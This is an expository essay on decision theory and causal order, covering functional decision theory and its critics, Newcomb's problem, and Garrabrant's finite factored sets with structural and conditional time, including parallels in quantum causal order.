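Opponents reply that some counterpossibles seem plainly false. The philosopher Daniel Nolan gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. Nolan and others therefore add impossible worlds, in which false mathematics can hold, and rank them by closeness along with the possible ones.

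Timothy Williamson, who defends the view that all counterpossibles are true, argues that these impressions come from a rule of thumb that works only for possible suppositions. He also points out that one false sum quickly leads to others. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. Someone who got no answers right in a test would then have got one right. A defender of impossible worlds can reply that in the closest ones, ordinary arithmetic fails at some step in this chain. But then whether a counterpossible is true depends on how impossible worlds are ranked by closeness, and functional decision theory needs such a ranking to determine which mathematical facts change along with F.

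Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to resolve this dispute. They regard an agent's hypothetical scenarios as tools, like notes on scratch paper, which don't have to describe any real or possible world. They add that an agent needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mainly about how predictions of her would change, and that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. But a mathematician who explores an unproved conjecture doesn't yet know that it is false, while an agent may already have proved which act she will take, which is when spurious proofs arise.

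### Objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz made the criticisms public in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which argues that the theory gives bad advice. In one case, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might never have existed. He would rather exist in misery than not exist, so the theory recommends having children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

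Schwarz would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and sees it as a case where someone punishes agents for using causal decision theory. A different kind of agent may do better, but this doesn't make its choices rational. To build an agent that does well among others who can predict it, Schwarz would change what it wants and leave its way of reasoning alone. An agent that cares about other people or about keeping its word will cooperate, and others will be able to predict this.

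Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who predictably takes one box in Newcomb's problem gets the million, however they reason. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, and they have found no fair problem in which a rival theory does better. But they admit they can't define fairness exactly. For example, someone could punish everyone who acts as a copy of a particular functional decision theorist would. The outcome would depend only on what people do, but this agent would always lose and others might not.

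In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent can see the bomb, and she is the last person in the universe, so her choice affects nobody else. Under functional decision theory, she should take the left box. MacAskill considers this plainly wrong, because the agent knows exactly what will happen if she takes either box.

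Defenders reply that an agent who would take the left box almost never finds a bomb in it. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box gives her a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying, while a policy of taking the right box almost certainly costs her $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. They make a similar point about the unhappy father, arguing that in a family that follows a rule against having children, hardly anyone exists to benefit from it. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether an agent should follow the policy that was best before she knew her situation or choose the act that is best now that she knows it.

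### Six theories in one graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates this disagreement from the one about what depends on the agent's output. It uses the two-layer graphs described earlier, in which the decision rule has its own variable. An agent can treat her choice as evidence, as an intervention in a physical causal model, or as an intervention in a "logical-causal" model, where changing what her code does changes what every copy of it does. She can also be updateful, choosing an act based on her observations, or updateless, choosing a whole decision rule and ignoring her observations.

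This gives six theories. In the table, D is the act, R the rule, O the observations and U the utility. The second-to-last column gives the agent's choice in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and she sees that the large one is full. The last column gives her choice against an identical program.

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
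| Evidential | E[U given D, O] | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | E[U given do(D), O] | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | E[U given do(D), O], logical model | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E[U given R] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | E[U given do(R)] | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | E[U given do(R)], logical model | one box | one box | cooperate |

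The updateless causal theory recommends taking one box without appealing to logical dependence. The prediction depends physically on the agent's rule, so do(R) changes the prediction. In the transparent version with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who always takes both boxes expects $11,000. An agent who takes only the large box when it is full, and both otherwise, expects $990,010.

When an agent faces an identical program, the shared source code influences both programs' rules. In a physical model, intervening on the agent's rule does not change the other program's rule. It does so only in a logical-causal model. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define functional decision theory as a combination of updatelessness and a different notion of causation.

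The theories also differ in how an agent could learn what she needs to know. An evidential reasoner can record what similar agents did and what they received. A causal reasoner can randomly assign acts to similar agents, as long as the predictor doesn't foresee the assignment, and an updateless causal reasoner can randomly assign rules. Nobody knows of a corresponding experiment for logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers consider questionable. But an agent following the updateless evidential theory still has to condition on rules that she may be certain she won't adopt.

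Treating the rule as a separate variable also removes a loop from the transparent Newcomb problem. If the predictor fills the large box when he expects the agent to take one box, she could take one box when the large one is empty and both when it is full, which would make every prediction wrong. If the prediction depends on the act and the act depends on the prediction, the graph contains a cycle, and for this agent the equations have no solution. In the usual version, the predictor considers what she would do on seeing a full box, which is a fact about her rule. The prediction then depends on the rule, and the act depends on the rule and the prediction, so the graph has no cycle.

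### Two analyses with ordinary causal models

Two papers from 2026 analyze Newcomb's problem without supposing that mathematics could have been different. Neal, as described earlier, recommends both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, and one box if he simulates the agent's thoughts so closely that she may herself be the simulation. The argument for one box gives a probability of 1/2 to her being the real person and 1/2 to her being the simulation. If she is real, taking one box instead of two costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. The average causal effect of taking one box is therefore

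½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500,

so causal decision theory recommends one box, however accurate the predictor is.

This argument assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation is conscious and that a simulated agent would care what the real one receives. If the agent cared only about her own winnings, only the first term would count and she would take both boxes. Neal concludes that causal decision theory gives the right answer with either kind of predictor, and that functional decision theory is unnecessary when the simulation is accurate. Some simulations may be too accurate to count as statistical prediction but not accurate enough to be conscious, and Neal leaves open whether functional decision theory has an advantage in those cases. Neal also doubts that anyone could simulate a human closely enough, because small details can change a person's decision. A program in an artificial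 environment would be easy to duplicate exactly, but Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for a program is the same as for a human.

Sjölander asks which decision theory a policy-maker should teach to a whole population. The model includes a variable for the theory an agent follows. The policy-maker intervenes on this variable and compares the average winnings under each theory. The agent's theory may affect the prediction, for instance if the predictor measures brain activity that depends on how the agent reasons, but it has no effect if the predictor uses only age, sex and education.

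Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows causal rather than evidential decision theory. Causal reasoners take the extra $1,000 but lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so they do better if Δ is less than 0.001. The threshold is the same for the near-copy, because the trade-off in both cases is between a sure $1,000 and a small chance of influencing $1,000,000. The result assumes that agents have correct beliefs and that theories recommending the same act are equally easy to predict.

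The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. A predictor might predict people's choices very well from their education, because education influences which theory they adopt. If the policy-maker then taught everyone a new theory, the predictions would stay the same, so Δ would be zero. Even a large Δ wouldn't settle what an agent should do once she is in front of the boxes, because the teaching happens before the prediction. A causal reasoner could agree that schools should teach evidential decision theory and still take both boxes.

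## Time as an order between coarse and fine descriptions

Functional decision theory places the output of the agent's procedure before the prediction, although the agent acts after the prediction is made. The theory therefore needs an order other than clock time, and nobody has a general rule for finding it. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed deriving such an order from a structure that contains no arrows. His idea is that many causal loops appear because we use one variable for both a rough description of something and the thing in full detail.

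### Separating the model from the effects

In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant calls agency a form of time travel, because what will happen later influences what the agent does now. To avoid this loop, Garrabrant proposes putting the agent's model of the effects before the choice and the actual effects after it. Garrabrant treats two other cases the same way. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract version of the act comes before the predictor fills the boxes, and the physical act comes later. When two FairBots cooperate because each finds a proof about the other, the abstract proof comes before the detailed run of either program.

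One could say instead that there are several kinds of "before", so that the choice comes before the boxes from the agent's point of view but after them in physics. Garrabrant thinks this is right but insufficient. Each FairBot's cooperation seems to cause the other's, and it isn't clear which direction of time would go with which program.

Unrolling a loop by dates separates the earlier values of a quantity from its later values. Garrabrant wants to separate a coarse version of a quantity from a fine one, so we need a model that contains both. The coarse version is a function of the fine one. For example, a full record of the agent's movements determines whether she took one box. In a causal graph, the arrow would naturally go from the fine version to the coarse one, but Garrabrant's proposal requires the coarse version to come first.

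### A mean that fits no graph

Causal graphs also have a more general problem with variables that determine one another. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, show it with a list of values X, their mean Y, and a noisy reading Z of the mean. Suppose X is the result of rolling two dice. If they show 2 and 6, the mean is 4, and an instrument with an error of 1 gives a reading of 5. Three things are true of these variables:

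- Given Y, X and Z are independent. Once we know that the mean is 4, learning that the dice show 2 and 6 tells us nothing more about the reading.
- Given X, Y and Z are independent. The dice already determine the mean, so learning the mean adds nothing.
- Z is not independent of X and Y taken together.

No graph has exactly these independences. Two variables with an arrow between them are never d-separated, so the first fact rules out an arrow between X and Z, and the second rules out an arrow between Y and Z. But then nothing connects Z to the other two, which contradicts the third fact. Adding hidden variables doesn't help, because d-separation always obeys the intersection axiom, by which the first two facts would make Z independent of X and Y together.

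The obvious graph, X → Y → Z, still works for calculating the effects of interventions, but it doesn't imply the second independence. This matters when inferring causal order from data, because the usual methods search for a graph that matches the observed independences exactly.

An older test, D-separation with a capital D, allows some variables to determine others. But Mayer (2025), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, points out that the test ignores which function determines them. Suppose one variable is the pair of results from two coin tosses, and another is the first result, taken from that pair. A chain of arrows leads from the second coin to the last variable, although the second coin makes no difference to it.

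Researchers who study levels of description usually give each level its own causal model. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes the standard requirement that interventions at the two levels have consistent results. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes how this can fail when two detailed interventions correspond to the same coarse one but have different effects. Setting the dice to 2 and 6 gives the same mean as setting them both to 4, but if a prize depends on the higher die, a model that contains only the mean can't predict the prize correctly in both cases. Even where the requirement holds, it relates whole models and doesn't determine whether a coarse variable in one comes before a fine variable in the other.

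### Factored sets and histories

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts with a finite set of possible worlds instead of a graph. A factored set is such a set written as a product of factors, so every combination of factor values gives exactly one world. For example, two coin tosses give four worlds (HH, HT, TH and TT) and two factors, the first toss and the second toss.

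A variable is any question that has one answer in each world. "Do the coins match?" is as much a variable as "What did the first coin show?" The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value:

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| First coin | first coin |
| Second coin | second coin |
| Whether the coins match | both coins |
| Number of heads | both coins |
| Number of tosses | empty |

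The last history is empty because the number of tosses is 2 in every world.

A smallest set always exists, because if two sets of factors each fix a variable, the factors they have in common fix it too. Suppose two worlds agree on the common factors. We can turn one into the other in two steps, first changing only factors outside the first set and then only factors outside the second. Neither step changes the variable, so it has the same value in both worlds. This works because the factors can take any combination of values, so the world between the two steps exists.

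Two definitions follow:

- X and Y are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is before Y in structural time if Y's history contains all of X's history. It is strictly before Y if Y's history also contains something else.

The first coin is therefore strictly before the match. The two coins are structurally independent, and neither is before the other. The match and the number of heads have the same history, so they are simultaneous.

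Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, compares this order to one in relativity. If one event causes another, everything that could have influenced the first could also have influenced the second.

### Independence in every distribution

The main theorem connects histories with statistics by showing that X and Y are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, which requires histories given an event. If the factors are the two dice and the instrument's error, this conditional version gives all three facts about the mean.

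The word "every" rules out numerical coincidences. Let q be the probability that the second coin lands heads. The coins match with probability q if the first shows heads, and with probability 1 − q if it shows tails. When q is 1/2 these are equal, so the first coin is statistically independent of the match even though their histories overlap. When q is 0.51, they are dependent. (Garrabrant and colleagues make this point by biasing the first coin instead, but that would leave the two independent.)

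One direction of the theorem is easy, since variables that depend on separate, independent factors are statistically independent. The other direction is harder and uses the fact that statistical independence can be written as a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the factors' values. A polynomial that is zero throughout even a small region is zero everywhere, so an independence that survives all small changes to the probabilities must come from the structure.

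Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any loop-free causal graph into a factored set. For each variable, and each combination of values of its direct causes, they add a factor that gives the variable's value in that case. Shah's version of the example, in which rain makes a sidewalk wet, has three factors: whether it rains, whether the sidewalk gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't. The history of "rain" contains only the first factor, and the history of "wet sidewalk" contains all three, so the rain is strictly before the wetness.

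A chain of arrows leads from one variable in the graph to another exactly when the first is strictly before the second in the factored set. The theory therefore puts the variables in a causal graph in the same order as the graph does, and extends that order to all functions of those variables.

### Why strict loops cannot occur

Suppose X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z. Then Y's history contains X's history and at least one more factor, and Z's history contains Y's and at least one more. Z's history is therefore larger than X's, so Z can't be strictly before X. The same holds for a chain of any length.

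It also follows that a coarse version of a variable is never later than the fine version. Factors that fix the full result of both dice also fix their mean, so every factor in the history of the mean is also in the history of the full result. Garrabrant's diagnosis depends on the order running in this direction.

A coarse version is never later than the fine one, but it is strictly earlier only if it ignores some factor completely, as the result of the first coin ignores the second. Changing either of two dice can change their mean, so the mean and the full result have the same history and are simultaneous. Rounding or averaging can discard much of the detail without making the coarse version earlier.

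Some decisions have the required structure. Suppose the weather determines whether a woman spends her day off outdoors or indoors. She foresees that she will be outdoors, and her mood then determines whether she hikes or swims. On a wet day, it would determine whether she goes to a museum or the cinema. Everything else about the day depends on a third factor. Her forecast, "I will be outdoors", has only the weather in its history. The history of her choice also includes her mood, and the history of the full day includes all three factors. The forecast is a coarse description of the day. It comes strictly before the choice, which comes strictly before the full description. If we used a single variable for the forecast and the full day, it would have to come both before and after the choice.

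### Newcomb's problem with three factors

A small version of Newcomb's problem needs three factors with two values each:

1. The choice: one box or both.
2. A detail of the act: the agent uses her left hand or her right.
3. The predictor's error: the prediction is right or wrong.

If the predictor is perfect, the third factor has only one possible value and drops out. The variables then have these histories:

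| Variable | Perfect predictor | Predictor who can err |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse choice (one box or both) | 1 | 1 |
| Full act, including the hand | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Contents of the opaque box | 1 | 1, 3 |
| Money she receives | 1 | 1, 3 |

With a perfect predictor, the contents of the box are strictly before the full act, as they are in clock time, but simultaneous with the coarse choice. The act and the choice are different variables, so the predictor can fill the box before the agent acts without the contents being settled before the choice.

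If the predictor can err, the box and the full act are unordered, since each depends on a factor that the other does not. The coarse choice is strictly before both. The order no longer reflects that the predictor filled the box yesterday and the agent acts today. In Filan's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant accepts this kind of result, saying that a noisy forecast of an event gets no arrow to the event.

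Filan also asks what detail is missing from a perfect prediction of whether someone takes one box or two. Garrabrant answers that the prediction and the choice are in effect one variable, and that this version of Newcomb's problem only seems to contain a loop because logical and physical time run in different directions. A real loop could arise if the agent can examine the prediction while deciding, because she could then do the opposite. She also couldn't simulate every step of her own computation inside that computation. Any prediction she can examine therefore has to be coarser than what it predicts.

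The order depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the first factor fixes the prediction instead, and the third is a slip that makes the agent depart from what the predictor detected. The box is now strictly before the choice. If half of all agents take one box and 1% of predictions are wrong, both versions can give the same probabilities for every combination of choice and prediction, but they support different advice. Changing the first factor in the original version also changes the prediction, which favours taking one box. An agent in the second version who controls only the slip can't affect the box, and gains $1,000 by taking both. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) likewise concludes that the two standard recommendations assume different graphs relating the choice to the prediction.

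We can sometimes use data to tell the two versions apart. In an example that Shah describes, any two of three yes-or-no variables determine the third. If exactly one pair is independent, then in every factored set that fits the data, those two variables come strictly before the third. The choice, the prediction and whether the prediction is wrong are three such variables. Suppose 60% of agents take one box and the predictor errs 1% of the time whatever they choose. Errors are then independent of the choice but not of the prediction, because about 0.7% of one-box predictions are wrong, compared with 1.5% of two-box predictions. We would infer that the choice comes before the prediction.

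If exactly half of agents take one box, errors are independent of both, and the method gives no answer. A commenter on *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant's talk introducing the theory, gives an everyday example. Whether people are above the median height is independent of whether their height and age are on the same side of their medians, but height doesn't come before age. Garrabrant's method assumes that no probabilities have such special values.

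Even if we can infer that the choice comes first, a two-boxer need not change her mind. In this theory, the inference means only that whatever fixes the choice also helps to fix the prediction. If an earlier state of her brain always determines her choice, the theory treats the two as the same variable, and she can still say it is too late to change it.

### Solving the loop first

Structural time has no strict loops by definition, so their absence from a factored set doesn't show that the situation has none. To write down a factored set, we need to know which worlds are possible, and if the variables depend on each other, finding out means solving their equations. The loops from earlier sections come out as follows:

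- X = Y and Y = X, with values 0 and 1, has two worlds. The only factor picks one of them, and X and Y are simultaneous.
- X = Y and Y = 1 − X has no worlds at all.
- X = 0.5Y + U₁ and Y = 0.5X + U₂ has the solution X = (4U₁ + 2U₂)/3 and Y = (2U₁ + 4U₂)/3. If U₁ and U₂ are factors with finitely many values, X and Y both have both factors in their histories, so they are simultaneous.

Real feedback therefore appears as a tie. The tie is consistent, but it leaves out information that a causal model would include. For example, the rearranged version of the last loop, described earlier, has the same solution and gives the same factored set as the original, but do(X = 4) has a different effect on Y.

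The proposal does better with loops that come from treating two variables as one. If separating the forecast from the outcome gives them different histories, and the choice falls between them, the original description was mistaken. If they still have the same history, the circularity remains. Garrabrant's 2021 paper presents the application to loops as speculation and warns that some of its ideas may lead nowhere.

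### What a forecast can depend on

If a forecast comes strictly before a choice, the choice depends on some factor that the forecast ignores. The forecast "I will be outdoors" ignores the woman's mood, so it can't distinguish hiking from swimming. If she instead correctly forecasts every hike and every swim, then on dry days her forecast also depends on her mood, which makes the forecast and the choice simultaneous. A forecast can therefore depend on a coarse part of the choice that is already settled, but it can't reveal the whole choice and still come strictly before it.

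However, an agent can compare her options without knowing which she will choose. She needs only a list of what would happen under each. Suppose one factor fixes how enjoyable a hike would be, another fixes how enjoyable a swim would be, and a third breaks ties. The list comes strictly before the choice because it depends only on the first two factors, while the choice depends on all three.

This is closer to how agents deliberate, but it differs from Garrabrant's picture of a model that is a coarse version of the actual effects. On the actual day, she finds out either how enjoyable the hike was or how enjoyable the swim was, but the list contains both, so it includes the result of the option she rejects as a basic fact about the world. The agent facing the $5 and $10 bills lacked this kind of fact, and a factored set contains it only if the modeller puts it there.

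### Two copies of the coarse variable

*Saving Time* ends with a worry about drawing a coarse variable before the fine one. Suppose a graph has an arrow from the coarse choice to the full act. We can add a second copy of the coarse choice after the full act, since the act determines it. The two copies always have the same value, so what stops us from swapping them and putting the copy we wanted first last?

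The question does not arise in factored sets, because two variables that agree in every world are one variable, with one history. If X and X′ carry the same information, it makes no sense to ask which one Y responds to. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant calls this view "variable non-realism" and regards it as perhaps the deepest difference from Pearl's approach.

Pearl's approach uses interventions to give that question a meaning. Suppose a note always states correctly which box an agent will take. Altering the note would change her act if she reads and obeys it, but not if someone writes it by watching her through a window. A factored set doesn't distinguish these cases as long as nobody can alter the note. If we add tampering as a factor, even a very unlikely one, it is in the history of the note in both cases, but in the history of the act only if she obeys the note. The answer to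 the swapping worry therefore depends on which other worlds the modeller includes.

An example from the discussion below the 2021 talk also shows an order that doesn't depend on mechanism. Alice knows the numbers inside three envelopes, and Bob knows the numbers inside ten, including Alice's three. They may have looked separately, Alice may have told Bob about her three, or Bob may have looked at all ten and told Alice about three. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's in every case, even when she got it from him. The commenter who gave the example concludes that "before" means something like depending on fewer basic facts. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind FairBot, agrees that it isn't quite right to call this relation causal.

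### What the theory does not yet cover

The theory still doesn't cover the FairBots, which helped to motivate it. Neither program uses chance, so once we know their code there is only one possible world. Every variable is then constant and every history is empty, which makes the abstract proof simultaneous with the programs' runs. To place the proof before the runs, we would need a set of worlds that differ in their mathematical facts.

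Garrabrant had hoped to get probabilities for such worlds from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One obstacle is a pattern that two fair coins can show. The first coin is independent of the second, and also of whether the two match, but knowing both the second coin and whether they match determines the first. Structural independence never has this pattern, because a history that shares no factor with either of two other histories shares none with the two combined. Garrabrant expects the pattern to occur often, at least approximately, among logical probabilities.

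Work on infinite sets has made more progress. The original theory covers only finite sets, because in an infinite set there may be no smallest set of factors that fixes the answer to a question. For example, to work out whether an infinite series of coin tosses contains finitely many heads, we need only the tosses after the tenth, or after any other point. No toss belongs to all these sets of tosses, so the factors they have in common don't fix the answer.

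The theorem also fails when there are infinitely many tosses. The event that every toss lands heads and the event that every toss lands tails both depend on all the tosses. But in every distribution where the tosses are independent, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the two events are statistically independent.

Mayer solves both problems by choosing a reference distribution and comparing it only with distributions that assign probability zero to the same events. Differences that occur with probability zero can then be ignored. The number of heads is either finite with probability one or infinite with probability one, so the question has an empty history. In this setting, Mayer proves the main theorem for infinitely many factors and for continuous variables, which include the quantities in most feedback systems.

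Nobody has given decision problems a comparable treatment. Shah noted in 2021 that Garrabrant had not yet applied the theory to embedded agents, although such agents were part of the motivation for it. The 2024 paper only suggests in its closing discussion that the theory may help with systems that refer to themselves.

Under the 2021 paper's definition, an agent observes a fact when her choice is structurally independent of whether the fact holds and would make no difference to anything she cares about if the fact did not hold. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the contents depend partly on her choice, so she doesn't observe them in this sense even though she can see them. This gives her a reason not to take the contents as given, but it isn't a rule for choosing. A full theory would also need to specify which factors belong to the agent and what would happen if she changed them.

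## Conditional time

A factored set gives any two variables one order, which covers all possible worlds at once. But the direction of influence sometimes depends on circumstances. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) gives the example of a car, whose engine drives the wheels when it goes uphill, while the wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill. For cases where time seems to run in different directions under different assumptions, Garrabrant defined a version of structural time that depends on an assumed event E:

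X is before Y given E if the history of Y given E contains the history of X given E.

X is strictly before Y given E if the history of Y given E contains everything in the history of X given E and something else. To use this definition, we need to know what a history is once an event has ruled out some of the worlds.

### Histories given an event

The history of X given E is the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements:

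1. In the worlds where E holds, these factors fix the value of X.
2. E splits along these factors. If we take two worlds in E, and combine the values of these factors in one with the values of all other factors in the other, the result is also in E.

Without an assumed event, the second requirement always holds, because every combination of factor values is a possible world. But if we assume the event E that two coins match, only the worlds HH and TT remain. Combining the first coin from HH with the second from TT gives HT, which is not in E, so E doesn't split along the first coin alone.

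Without the second requirement, there might be no smallest set. Given that the coins match, either coin alone fixes the value of the first, but these two one-coin sets have no factor in common, and the empty set doesn't fix it. Mayer also points out that we could then assign each coin a history containing only itself, so the coins would count as structurally independent although they always show the same side.

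The requirement also means that adding a factor to a suitable set can make it unsuitable. If there is a third coin, that coin alone fixes its own value, and E splits along it. But E does not split along the first and third coins together, because the first is tied to the second.

Many conditions do not change the order of X and Y. Garrabrant proves that if a variable shares no factors with X, then learning its value does not change the history of X. A condition can therefore change the order of X and Y only if it shares factors with at least one of them.

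### An order that reverses

Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be three fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let U₂ xor U₃ be 0 if U₂ and U₃ agree and 1 if they differ.

- If U₁ = 0, then X = U₂ and Y = U₂ xor U₃.
- If U₁ = 1, then X = U₂ xor U₃ and Y = U₂.

| Condition | History of X | History of Y | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | U₁, U₂, U₃ | U₁, U₂, U₃ | simultaneous |
| U₁ = 0 | U₂ | U₂, U₃ | X strictly before Y |
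| U₁ = 1 | U₂, U₃ | U₂ | Y strictly before X |

We can also write the example as a causal model. When U₁ is 0, Y = X xor U₃, which gives an arrow from X to Y. When U₁ is 1, X = Y xor U₃, which gives an arrow from Y to X. A graph that covers both cases needs both arrows, so it contains a loop, even though only one arrow matters in any world. The equations have exactly one solution after every intervention, so the model is simple in the sense defined earlier.

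We can infer the order of X and Y from data on their values if the coins are biased, but not if they are fair, because then all four combinations of values are equally likely in either order. Suppose U₂ is 1 with probability 0.3 and U₃ is 1 with probability 0.1. When U₁ is 0, the probability that X and Y differ is 10% whether X is 0 or 1, but it depends on Y: 21% if Y is 1 and 5% if Y is 0. We would infer that X comes first, by the same reasoning that put the choice before the prediction in Newcomb's problem. When U₁ is 1, X and Y swap roles, so we would infer that Y comes first.

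The overall order can contradict the order in every separate case. Suppose we toss two coins, and let X be whether they match. Let Y be the result of one of these coins, with a third coin determining which one. X depends on the first two coins and Y on all three, so X is strictly before Y. But once we know how the third coin landed, Y depends on only one of the first two coins while X still depends on both, so Y is strictly before X. This resembles Simpson's paradox in statistics, where a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

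The example also shows a gap in the usual explanation of structural time. Garrabrant and colleagues write that if we learn the factors one at a time, the earlier variable is always determined first or at the same time. Suppose we learn that the third coin selects the first coin, and then see the first coin. We now know Y but not X, although X is earlier. The explanation works only if "determined" means that we know every factor in the variable's history, including factors that no longer matter, which conditional time leaves out.

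### How a condition can create a tie

Assuming an event can create circular relations between variables as well as remove them. Two independent coins are unordered, but given that they match, each has both coins as its history, so each is before the other. This is a tie and not a strict loop, since the argument that ruled out strict loops applies to histories given any single event.

Statisticians call the corresponding effect selection bias. Suppose half of a college's applicants are good at mathematics, half are good at sport, and the two talents are independent. The college admits everyone who has at least one of them. Among admitted students, everyone who is bad at mathematics is good at sport, but only half of those who are good at mathematics are. In a causal graph, both talents have arrows into admission, so d-separation allows them to be dependent given admission without an arrow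 from one to the other. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) defines an operation for conditioning a whole causal model on this kind of selection.

Given admission, each talent is before the other in conditional time, but this doesn't mean that practising sport would improve a student's mathematics. Selection can also create a strict order. Given that the first of three coins matches the second, the first coin is strictly before the combined result of the second and third, although the first coin and that result share no factor without the condition.

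These problems disappear if the event restricts each factor separately, as "U₁ = 0" does. Such an event splits along any set of factors, so conditioning on it can remove factors from a history but can't add any. Variables that were structurally independent therefore stay so. Allowing only such events, however, would exclude much of what an agent observes. In the three-factor version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box and the predictor is right, or if she takes both and the predictor is wrong. This event restricts two factors jointly, as the event that two coins match does. Given that the box is full, her choice and the predictor's error are each before the other.

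### Mixtures of causal graphs

When statisticians combine data from different settings, the causal order can reverse from one setting to another. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* adds a variable for the context and fits one model to all the data. For the car, that model's graph must contain a loop. *Causal Discovery with a Mixture of DAGs* (2019) combines all the arrows from several loop-free graphs into a "fused graph", which may contain loops.

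Such cycles make experiments harder to design. Varici, Katz and Wei (2024), in *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs*, use interventions to find the arrows in at least one of the graphs. If combining the graphs creates no cycles, their method intervenes on no more variables at a time than necessary. Otherwise it may intervene on more, and the excess is limited by the number of variables one would have to fix to break all the cycles.

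The alternative is to keep the contexts separate, which is closer to conditional time. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) studies systems that have no loop in any single context. It proves that testing for independence within each context and merging the results recovers the combined graph, except for the arrows involving the context variable. The proof assumes no hidden common causes and no coincidental independences in the data.

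When contexts are kept apart, an arrow can be missing from one of them for different reasons. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) distinguishes a "descriptive" graph, which reflects the values that occur in a context, from a "physical" graph, which records changes in the mechanisms. Suppose a water pipe bursts only in freezing weather. Temperature doesn't affect whether the pipe bursts in summer, because it never falls low enough, or in winter if someone has insulated the pipe perfectly. Temperature drops out of the history of the burst in both cases, so conditional time is descriptive and doesn't show whether a mechanism has changed.

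### Causal order in physics

Physicists study a similar question about experimenters, or "parties", who each receive a system, choose an operation, record a result and pass the system on. With two parties, a definite causal order means that one of them, perhaps chosen at random, acts first, and the other's choice can't affect the first one's result. With three, the party that acts first can determine the order of the other two. In an example from *Multipartite Causal Correlations* (2016), party 1 acts first, and party 2 acts before party 3 if party 1's input is 0 and after party 3 if it is 1.

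The coin example covers this case if an earlier party sets U₁. If U₁ is a coin toss at the start, the example is only a random choice between two fixed orders. A factored set represents both cases the same way, but physicists call the order "dynamical" only when an earlier party sets U₁. Mothe, Abbott and Branciard (2025), in *Correlations and quantum circuits with dynamical causal order*, find a third possibility, which requires at least four parties. The order emerges as the parties act and could not have been settled in advance, yet no party's choice of input influences the order of later parties.

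As with the coins, the overall graph can contain a loop even though every run has a definite order. *Cyclic Quantum Causal Models* (2020) describes a process with a cyclic causal model, in which a control value sets the order of two operations. Wechs, Abbott and Branciard prove in *All causally separable quantum processes are quantum circuits with classical control* (2026) that any process with a well-defined causal order, for any number of parties, can run on a circuit where this kind of control, using only non-quantum information, determines who acts next.

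Their definition of a well-defined order is recursive. Some party acts first, and whatever that party does, the remaining process for the others must also have a well-defined order. The condition that sets the order therefore always comes before the operations it orders. Garrabrant's definition allows any event as the condition, including one that depends on both variables, such as two coins matching.

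Conditional time has no counterpart in the quantum switch, which Costa, Rubino and colleagues review in *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026). The switch's control is a quantum system in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Neither "A before B" nor "B before A" describes what happens, so we cannot recover either order by assuming that some event occurred. A growing number of experiments report implementing the switch, although physicists still debate how to interpret them.

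### Forecasts and predictors

Garrabrant suggested that conditional time could help to flatten some causal loops, but wrote that it was plausible, not clear, that the notion has any important philosophical meaning. No later work appears to have used conditional time. The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues uses histories given an event to define conditional independence, but defines structural time only in the unconditional case.

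Conditional time could locate a circularity more precisely. Suppose the woman planning her day off correctly forecasts "hike", "swim" or "indoors". Given a dry day, this forecast is simultaneous with her choice, as before. Given a wet day, the forecast is always "indoors", so its history is empty. It then comes strictly before her choice between a museum and the cinema, so only dry days involve a loop.

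Conditional time doesn't help with the two FairBots, because their histories are empty whatever we assume.

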